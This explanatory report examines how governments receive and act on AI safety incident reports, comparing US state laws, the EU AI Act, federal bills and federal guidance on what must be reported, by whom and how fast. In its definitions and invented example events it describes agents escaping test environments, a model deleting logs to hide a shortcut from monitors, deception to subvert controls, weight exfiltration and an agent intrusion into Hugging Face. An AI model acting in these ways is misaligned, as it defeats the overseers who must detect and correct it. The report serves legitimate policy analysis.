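# Government oversight of AI safety incidents: which agencies should hold authority, and how mandatory reporting is designed

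## What incident oversight is and what it asks of government

Incident oversight is the part of AI governance that starts once something has gone wrong with an AI system, or nearly has. For example, a company may find that its model has left the test environment it was supposed to stay in, that an outsider has copied the model's parameters, or that a customer has used it to do serious damage. Oversight rules determine which body the company must tell and what that body may do. Most other rules for advanced AI apply earlier, for instance by requiring tests before release or a published safety plan, but these earlier checks miss some problems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives two reasons: some capabilities come to light only after release, and systems this complex tend to produce severe accidents sooner or later.

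The worry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies increasingly run them as agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little human supervision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for computing power. Laws usually identify frontier developers, the companies that train these models, by numerical thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending. A capability test goes out of date more slowly, but a numerical threshold is quicker to check and harder to dispute.

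### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers think of an accident as the end of a chain, and Wei and Heim adapt that chain to AI. It begins with a hazard, which is a condition or capability that could cause harm, such as a model's skill at writing attack software. The hazard becomes a "situation" when it meets an environment where it can do damage, for example when the developer releases that model to the public. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of luck or someone else's intervention. Wei and Heim give the example of a model that produces a political deepfake, which social media platforms remove before it spreads. The chain ends with the harm event.

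The first two links are conditions and the last two are events, and people find them in different ways. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, can discover a hazard in the laboratory. People can detect an event only once the system has acted on something, and the first person to notice often works outside the developer.

Definitions of "incident" vary. Wei and Heim include near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich democracies, reserves the word for harm that actually happened. Here, an incident means an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits set for it, and a near miss means an event that could have become an incident but did not. Each law narrows these terms in its own way.

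The phrase "broke the limits set for it" matters because an AI system can do that without hurting anyone. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company feels the effect. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. If an agent escapes its test environment and touches nothing of value, that is a near miss on Wei and Heim's chain but a full incident under the federal guidance.

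Near misses deserve attention mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, because the data do not exist. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

### The tasks, and who holds them

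"Oversight" covers at least six jobs, which call for different staff and different legal powers:

- Receiving reports. This takes a designated receiving agency, a secure channel and someone on duty at night. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center shows how modest the job can be: it takes calls about spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then routes each one to the agency responsible.
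- Judging urgency. First reports are thin. For severe cases Wei and Heim suggest a short notice soon after discovery, with details to follow, so that officials can decide whether to step in while the company is still investigating.
- Investigating causes. Investigators need the agent's logs, access to the engineers and enough expertise to doubt the company's own account. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent board for this, which would also recommend fixes.
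- Ordering corrections. Only a body with legal authority over the company can do this.
- Stopping a model in an emergency. An emergency order suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent danger. It is the most intrusive power on the list and leaves the least time for getting the facts right.
- Publishing lessons, so that a second company can avoid the first one's failure.

The last job, combining and comparing reports, is easy to neglect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that each reporting duty in its sample requires a single actor to report on what it controls. None requires anybody to combine reports across providers or compare them across models. If three developers reported the same failure in the same month, there might be nobody in government responsible for connecting the reports.

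A government can give all six jobs to one agency or split them among several, as the United States does in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and has no regulatory authority, which Wei and Heim give as one reason outside parties cooperate with it. NASA collects confidential reports from aviation workers. Splitting the jobs builds trust, but it slows the response to a crisis and can lead to too many reporting requirements. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had created at least 45 incident reporting requirements by 2023, some of them duplicates. A single agency avoids the duplication, but companies then have to confide in the same body that can punish them.

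The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that receiving incident reports does not equip an agency to act on them. It separates three activities that policy debates tend to blur. Information sharing is continuous, runs in many directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice from a company to an authority after a defined event. Incident response means containing the damage, and the developer's own staff do most of it. The Forum's preference for narrow reporting duties is unsurprising, since its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would have to file the reports. Its warning about capacity still seems right. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* records the opposite gap in two countries. Canada has an AI evaluation body and the United Arab Emirates has a financial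 supervisor that could receive reports, but neither country requires anyone to send them.

Incident oversight depends on someone noticing the incident. One study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of incidents. A government that takes reports only from developers will miss any incident that their monitoring misses.

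### Learning and accountability

Governments collect incident reports for two main purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means understanding a failure well enough to prevent the next one. Accountability means making whoever was responsible fix the problem or pay for it, and deterring carelessness in others. Wei and Heim, who studied nine safety-critical industries, write that systems rarely serve both purposes because the two usually call for opposite designs.

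Learning from incidents requires many candid reports, including reports of mistakes that caused no harm. The most useful ones come from the people who made the mistakes, and they write freely only if the report cannot hurt them. This favors voluntary, confidential reporting to a body without power to punish. Accountability requires complete, verifiable reports of the worst events, with names attached, especially from companies that would rather keep quiet, which favors a legal duty to report and a regulator that can impose penalties. If a government uses one channel for both purposes, every engineer who fills in the form knows that it may become evidence. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is just what a plaintiff or prosecutor would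 want.

The best evidence for the learning design comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA handed the system to NASA because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railroad regulator copied the design, also with NASA as administrator, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Unlike in aviation, removing the name from a report may not hide who wrote it, because there are so few frontier developers.

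There is also evidence for the benefits of accountability. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because firms became more careful once they knew they would have to report breaches.

The claim that dual-purpose systems are rare is somewhat less firm than it sounds. It rests on earlier work on health care and aviation. Wei and Heim's own review could not have counted mixed systems because it classes each system under one purpose or the other, and they concede that the two purposes are not always mutually exclusive in practice. The conflict of incentives is still plausible enough to plan for, and the usual remedy is to run two channels, one compulsory for serious events and one voluntary for the rest. Another option is to encourage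 candor in compulsory reports through a use restriction, a rule that limits how a report may be used against the company that filed it.

### Seven ways in which regimes differ

To compare reporting systems across industries, Wei and Heim sort them along seven dimensions. The same grid works for AI laws.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments report; a company, private database or public agency receives |
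| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The dimensions depend on one another. NASA's aviation system is meant for learning, so reports are voluntary, names are removed and the agency that receives the reports cannot punish anyone. Medical device makers must report to the Food and Drug Administration, a regulator that can take action in response. A law that takes one feature from each model, such as a heavy penalty combined with a request for frank accounts of near misses, will probably work poorly.

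The grid needs some additions for frontier AI. It doesn't include the deadline for filing a report, which legislators argue about a great deal. Wei and Heim also left emergency response systems out of their study, so it doesn't cover the power to stop a model. They concentrate on safety and rights incidents, in which a system harms people or violates their rights, and give less attention to security incidents, in which outsiders exploit the system. But the theft of a frontier model would be a security incident, and the laws on frontier developers cover some such thefts.

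### The American agencies and their vocabulary

Proposals in Washington repeatedly name the same few bodies. The Commerce Department promotes trade and industry, and its Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology. Commerce's standards institute, NIST, develops measurements and technical guidance that companies mostly follow by choice. NIST also houses CAISSI, the government's center for AI testing and standards, which was first called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. The Energy Department maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and runs national laboratories with some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Department of Homeland Security handles borders, disasters and domestic threats, and its agency CISA helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the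 intelligence agencies and advises the president. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The NSA is part of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, which runs the armed forces.

None of these agencies ordinarily supervises how a software company conducts its own experiments. In July 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) noted that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor CAISI had a mandate to receive compulsory AI incident reports or to enforce a duty to file them.

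Recent federal documents also use the phrase "super intelligence". In older writing it meant a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability, but the administration now uses it where others write "AI". The October guidance applies it to agents that companies are already training and testing, and the final "SI" in CAISSI stands for it.

### The position in December 2026

Some governments already require AI incident reporting, though the US federal government does not. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require frontier developers to report incidents. California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. China's 2023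 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content to the government, a duty that covers what models produce more than what agents do. Many other countries have little in place. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found reasonably stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing in fewer than 30% of them.

The White House is pressing AI developers to report safety incidents, but Congress has passed no law that requires frontier developers to do so. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump set up in the autumn, has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. At the start of December it also gave them until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). By mid-September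 House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with a reporting duty, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the floor.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills as of December 4, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt, or override, stronger state laws.

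## Which events must be reported

How a reporting rule defines an incident largely determines what the government will learn. Some definitions cover only events that have already caused harm. Others require only a breach of security or control, and a few include dangerous capabilities that nobody has used yet. The enacted laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The bills before Congress would require them earlier, but their wording is vaguer and they would probably produce many more reports.

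### Laws that wait for harm

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which has four triggers:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.)
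- A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* summarizes the definition of "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime without meaningful human intervention, or evading the control of its developer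 or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The injury conditions narrow the law considerably. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the country's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it to California unless someone was hurt. Even then, the injury might come months later, caused by people the developer has never heard of, and might never be traced to the theft. Lawmakers chose this limit when they amended the bill to restrict some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis from the California State Assembly.

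Only the deception trigger can require a report before anyone is hurt, and applying it takes difficult judgment. If a model lies to a monitoring system about which files it changed, the developer has to decide whether that lie demonstrates a materially higher chance of mass casualties, and it can often argue in good faith that one lie does not. The wording on catastrophic risk is also ambiguous about whether the harm itself has to reach the 50-person or billion-dollar level, or whether a smaller harm from the same kind of event is enough. Requiring the full level seems the more natural reading, and it would make reports under that trigger extremely rare.

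SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time, more broadly, in its whistleblower protections. Under that definition, which FindLaw reproduces, a theft of model weights also counts if it leads to property damage, and the model can be any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), whatever its size. An employee's job can therefore involve critical safety incidents that the employer has no duty to report. For models below the frontier threshold, the reporting section, as CounselStack prints it, only encourages developers to report.

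New York adopted California's definition of a safety incident after its legislature had first passed a different one. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) tied safety incidents to "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. It also prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that replaced the old test with California's, and Gluck describes the two states' incident definitions as identical. The amendments halved the casualty threshold but also added California's injury conditions. One difference that may matter later is that New York's regulators can write rules to shape how the act works, so they might be able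 to clarify a term such as "loss of control" without going back to the legislature.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and its definition also depends on harm that has occurred. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
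- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European definition covers much that California's leaves out. If a chatbot's advice led one user to take a fatal overdose, the event could qualify in Europe. It would not qualify in California, because nobody stole the weights, nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. No American definition discussed here includes violations of rights. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European definition, like the OECD's, does not include near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains that, for general-purpose models, a Code of Practice details the reporting duty for companies that sign it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending the EU's main reporting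 article to all types of incidents, classified under a common taxonomy.

### Bills that start earlier

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, keeps California's four triggers but removes the injury conditions from two of them, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control. Deception still counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill also changes the definition of "catastrophic risk" by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replacing California's standard of expert-level help with help that is not publicly available.

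The weights trigger is clear but broad. Read literally, it covers an employee who opens a weights file without permission. "Loss of control" is harder to interpret because the bill never defines it. On a broad reading, a developer must file a federal report whenever an agent gets out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test it. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control only when it cannot stop the model. If an agent spent ten minutes on the open internet before an engineer shut it down, the developer would have to report it only under the broad reading.

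*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, summarizes the definition without adding any explanation of "loss of control." The bill's rulemaking section covers the format of reports and the size thresholds for developers, but it doesn't expressly give anyone the power to define the phrase. Unless Congress closes this gap, each company will decide for itself what the phrase means.

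Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add wording on containment after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, so the July triggers may not be final. Hashim and colleagues count the revised version among the serious bills of December.

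Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had already introduced a broader bill on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists seven kinds of "reportable activity":

- behavior which suggests that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain access that nobody granted
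- theft of weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out
- capabilities that could materially speed up cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially accelerate or automate AI research, where the developer believes this could seriously affect national security or public safety
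- capabilities that could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise obtain
- lucky escapes, in which one of the events above was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it
- anything else related to serious harm that the Secretary of Commerce adds by rule

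None of these categories requires an injury. Three of them cover capabilities, which Wei and Heim would class as hazards, the first stage of their chain. That fits awkwardly with a duty that begins when reportable activity "has occurred", because a capability tends to grow gradually over a training run and somebody has to decide when it became reportable. The cyber category may also cover nearly every new frontier model, since the federal guidance of October 2026 already assumes that cutting-edge systems have advanced cyber capabilities. If every release qualifies, the report becomes a kind of registration, and the agency learns little from receiving one.

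The category for AI research has the opposite problem. It applies to a model that shows the ability to do such research "when unprompted", but companies that use models for research generally tell them to do it. Read strictly, it would exclude the ordinary case in which a developer assigns a team of agents to improve its next model, which the drafters probably didn't intend.

The category for evasive behavior is the broadest. It has no severity threshold and includes failed attempts. An agent that finds a command blocked and tries another way to finish its task has arguably tried to get around a safeguard. But Moran's bill instructs the Secretary to avoid ambiguity and undue burden, so the number of reports would depend heavily on regulations that do not yet exist.

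### Actions that nobody instructed

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary, but it has the most careful definition of agent misbehavior. A control incident requires significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This excludes an agent that follows a prompt injection (a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document the agent reads) and a model deliberately trained to misbehave on a secret cue. Examples of control incidents include an agent that makes unauthorized payments, contacts outsiders or operates physical machinery without permission.

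The exclusion is sensible because a hijacked agent leaves the company with a security hole to close and an attacker to find, while an agent that breaks its limits unprompted may have a fault from training that every copy of the model shares. But investigators may need days to tell the two apart. An agent that has just wiped a database looks the same in the first hour whether or not it acted on a planted instruction. If a law adopted this definition unchanged, a company could delay its report while it looked for an attacker to blame. The law could avoid this by requiring companies to report the incident first and classify it later.

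The guidance also defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. It does not define "significant". It recommends that companies set their own severity scores and lists a shared scale as future work.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining incidents by the claims a company makes about its system, rather than by a fixed list of events. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident. For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled user who is not a security specialist find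 and exploit software flaws. If such a user did so with the model's help, the company would have to report it, even if the user was a friendly researcher who attacked nobody.

This definition stays current because the argument changes with each model. It also makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know an event mattered, since the company wrote down in advance what mattered. But the company also writes its own triggers. A case with few specific claims produces few reportable incidents, so someone independent would have to review the cases before release. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, though he notes that companies could in principle write such cases for models they use internally.

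### Five invented events

The differences are easier to see with examples. Assume that the model in each one is already on public sale.

1. An outsider copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt.
2. An agent taking a test of its hacking skills slips out of the test environment, browses the internet for an hour and damages nothing.
3. A customer uses a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, to write scam messages that cost the victims $2 million.
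4. During routine coding work inside the company, a model deletes log entries to hide a shortcut from the monitoring system.
5. The company's testers discover that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a biological weapon.

| Definition | Weights stolen, no injury | Harmless exit from a test | Jailbreak used for fraud | Deception in ordinary use | New weapons capability |
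|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No | No | No | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | No | Possibly, as serious harm to property | No | No |
| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | Yes | Probably, as loss of control | No | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| Moran's bill | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
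| October guidance (voluntary) | No | Yes, if significant | No | Yes, if significant | No |
| Ortega's proposal | If the company's case relies on secure weights | If the case relies on containment | If the case relies on the safeguards that failed | If the case relies on monitoring | Almost certainly |

The state laws would require a report of at most one of these events, even though the stolen weights and the weapons capability are the sort of thing people had in mind when they called for such laws. Large developers must also send California periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their own internal use of models. These summaries might reveal the weapons capability, but they are a poor substitute for an alert because they are due only every three months.

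Nearly every definition excludes the fraud, although it is the only event on the list with actual victims. This is mostly deliberate, because the American measures are meant for rare and extreme events, and police and consumer agencies already deal with fraud. But a jailbreak that unlocks scam messages might also unlock help with a weapon, and a definition based only on what the customer did with the jailbreak would not cover that risk. Ortega's definition would cover the jailbreak if the company had relied on the bypassed safeguards in its argument.

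Fraud also makes incidents hard to count. Suppose the jailbreak spreads online and ten thousand people each use it for a small theft. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated failures of this kind are one incident or many. The answer can decide whether a duty applies, because the American definitions of catastrophic risk add up damage only within "a single incident". Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, companies combine related incidents that share a root cause, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The American definitions in the table have no equivalent, although Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce add combinations of circumstances by rule.

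### The dispute over near misses

Much of the disagreement over definitions is about whether companies must report events that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim, who list affiliations with the research organizations RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, include near misses in their working definition of an incident. They found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase's proposal for mandatory reporting also treats near misses as incidents.

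Precedent supports requiring reports of near misses. Ortega argues that American incident regimes for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research all cover near misses or early signs of harm. International aviation rules go further and require no-blame investigations of near misses, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* now scores countries on whether their reporting rules explicitly cover near misses and precursors of major risks.

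The best argument for requiring reports of less severe events is specific to frontier AI. The threshold for a catastrophe is so high that a duty limited to catastrophes would produce almost no reports until the disaster it was supposed to help prevent. An airline regulator can learn from a steady supply of small accidents, but an agency that receives reports only when a single AI incident causes 50 casualties would have no earlier cases to learn from.

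The Frontier Model Forum would keep reporting of near misses and other "precursor events" voluntary. It worries that a broad duty would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones, and that companies would interpret vague terms differently, making the data hard to compare. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if joining a sharing arrangement can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's member companies made such an arrangement in March 2025, agreeing to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the first year of exchanges led to concrete improvements in safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the arrangement's implementation and use unclear.

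The worry about volume is reasonable for a category as broad as Moran's evasive behavior, because a large developer runs enormous numbers of agents and small attempts to get around a blocked command may be routine. It is less convincing as an objection to reporting near misses in general. The Forum groups near misses with lower-severity incidents, but some could have caused severe harm, such as when an agent reaches a hospital's network and happens to leave before it changes anything. A law can set a severity threshold for potential harm, as it does for actual harm. The Forum's own channel also does not yet inform the government, because in its 2026 brief the Forum was still only planning to explore sharing with government partners.

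Some proposals take a middle position on near misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests keeping near-miss reports voluntary but rewarding them with either liability protection or "good faith" credit from regulators. Moran's bill requires a developer to report a near miss to the government if a third party stopped it or the user lacked the skill to carry it out. If the developer's own safeguards stopped it, the developer doesn't have to report it under that category.

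Moran's distinction has some appeal because it limits the number of reports and singles out the cases in which the company's defenses contributed nothing. But it discards useful information. If three safeguards failed and a fourth held, the company came close to an accident, which would normally interest an investigator, but the event would not count as a lucky escape. The test also depends on the word "only", so a company could avoid a report by showing that its safeguards played some small part. The October guidance's definition of a near miss applies whatever stopped the event.

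Requiring companies to report only the near misses that could have caused catastrophic harm, or that reached systems outside the company, would answer most of the Forum's objection about volume. Companies could report the rest voluntarily. FRONTIER's July text already partly does this without using the term "near miss", since it covers thefts of weights and losses of control that harm nobody.

### Behavior provoked by a test

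Developers try hard to make their models lie, cheat and sabotage in controlled tests so they can fix these problems before release. If they had to file a report every time they succeeded, the most thorough testers would file the most reports and look the worst. California, New York and the FRONTIER bill therefore exempt deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The exemption applies only to the deception trigger. Under FRONTIER, if testers ask a model to try to break out of its test environment and it reaches the open internet, the developer may still have to report a loss of control. That seems right, because the people whose systems it connects to did not agree to the test.

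Moran's exemption is narrower. It covers evasive behavior only if a test designed to provoke that behavior was the sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behavior does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. Under the last condition, a developer that catches a model lying in a test and has reason to expect the same lie in real use must report the result. But the developer makes that judgment, and testers are often still trying to find out whether test behavior carries over to real use.

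All of these exemptions depend on a test's purpose, which gives companies a reason to describe that purpose broadly. In the table's second event, the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an escape, so Moran's exemption does not apply. A company that labeled all of its experiments "control evaluations" could argue that it does. A regulator could limit this by requiring developers to record each test's purpose before running it.

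The incentives create a more serious problem. A developer can reduce the number of deceptions it has to report by making its model more honest, or by training the model against the lies that its monitors catch, which may leave the lies that they miss. The receiving agency would see fewer reports in either case. Results from tests designed to provoke deception could help tell the two apart, but the exemption keeps those results out of the reports. An agency that relies on incident counts would need to get test results another way, such as through an audit.

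A duty to report dangerous capabilities, by contrast, gives companies a reason not to test for them, because a company that never looks for a weapons capability may never have one to report. Moran's bill has no test exemption for cyber or weapons capabilities, and it could hardly have one, because companies usually discover these capabilities through testing. The bill does not require testing, however, and Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test. Ortega's approach avoids part of this problem, because a company would need evidence for its safety argument before releasing a frontier model, and much of that evidence would have to come from tests.

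## Who must report, how fast and what

Most American laws and bills use computing power to decide which companies must report. California, New York and the FRONTIER bill all set the threshold at models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. A developer would need 30,000 chips running for a little over three months to pass it, if each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and manages 40% of that during training. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

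As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the reporting threshold needs regular revision. The FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the threshold every two years and account for efficiency gains, but would only allow the Under Secretary to raise it. That seems backward, since better efficiency is a reason to lower it. If a future model matched today's best with half of 10^26 calculations, its developer would not have to report unless Congress changed the law.

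### Companies with money but no sales

Legislators add revenue tests to spare small companies. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives that reason for an early threshold of $100 million, and the enacted law sets it at $500 million a year. But in California and New York, revenue only determines which frontier developers count as "large" and owe extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Gluck shows that both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. New York's law exempts academic research at universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

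The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 that preceded FRONTIER, used revenue differently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer. Imagine a company that raises $5 billion from investors, spends $2 billion on AI development, trains a model past the computing threshold and sells nothing. With no revenue, it could lose control of one of the world's most capable models and would not have to report it under the draft.

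FRONTIER, introduced seven weeks later, has three tiers:

- A frontier developer is any company that trains a model past the computing line. It must report incidents, and it must publish a transparency report when it releases a model.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and register with the government.
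- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must also hire a licensed outside organization to keep assessing its safety measures.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office gives the same figures and confirms that each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. These figures are from July. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19, with the full text to follow.

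Under FRONTIER, the imaginary company has to report its incidents. It spends twice the amount required for the middle tier but stays in the bottom one, because a company must pass both tests to move up. It therefore doesn't have to produce a framework, undergo an audit or register. If it only uses its models internally, it doesn't have to produce a transparency report either, so incident reports are nearly all the government would get from it. The Commerce Department might not know the law covers the company, which would make a missing report hard to notice. Congress could close this gap by letting spending alone qualify a company for the middle tier, or by making every frontier developer register.

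### Designation by capability

The other House bill, Representative Moran's, gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill itself contains no computing or revenue figure. The House version directs the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable. It also covers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model past a threshold.

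This approach can cover an efficient model that a computing threshold would miss. But nobody has to report until the Secretary designates them, and the Secretary may need information from a developer to know that its model qualifies. This problem matters most when a new company has a surprisingly capable model, which is also when the government is least likely to have that information.

A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner's office also defines frontier models by capability. It covers any model that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so. The provision on modification could cover many models, because people with access to a model's weights can often train it to do things its developer never intended.

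Perhaps the best arrangement would use a computing threshold to cover the obvious companies from the first day and let an official add others by name. None of these texts clearly does both, although Moran's "other thresholds" would let the Secretary try.

### Reports from people outside the company

California, New York, Illinois and FRONTIER all require a reporting channel that is open to the public as well as to developers. Victims would use the same channel, since none of these texts gives them a separate one. The source for Illinois is a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. Moran's bill requires designated developers to report and doesn't mention anyone else.

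California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the receiving agency to review reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from the public. FRONTIER makes the same distinction. This is understandable, because a public form will attract many complaints about chatbots, but an agency that never reads public reports could miss one from a hospital whose systems an AI agent has entered. A simple fix would be to require a quick review of any report from an organization that says an AI system got into its network.

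California also lets employees who handle these risks take concerns to the state attorney general. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

### When the count starts

The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, and each law must also specify when the period begins. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The governor signed the law on July 6. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

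| Text | Ordinary deadline | What starts the count | If death or serious injury is imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery | 24 hours |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | 15 days | Discovery | 24 hours |
| New York | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| FRONTIER, July 2026 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
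| Moran's bill | 7 days | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Faster, but the Secretary sets the period |
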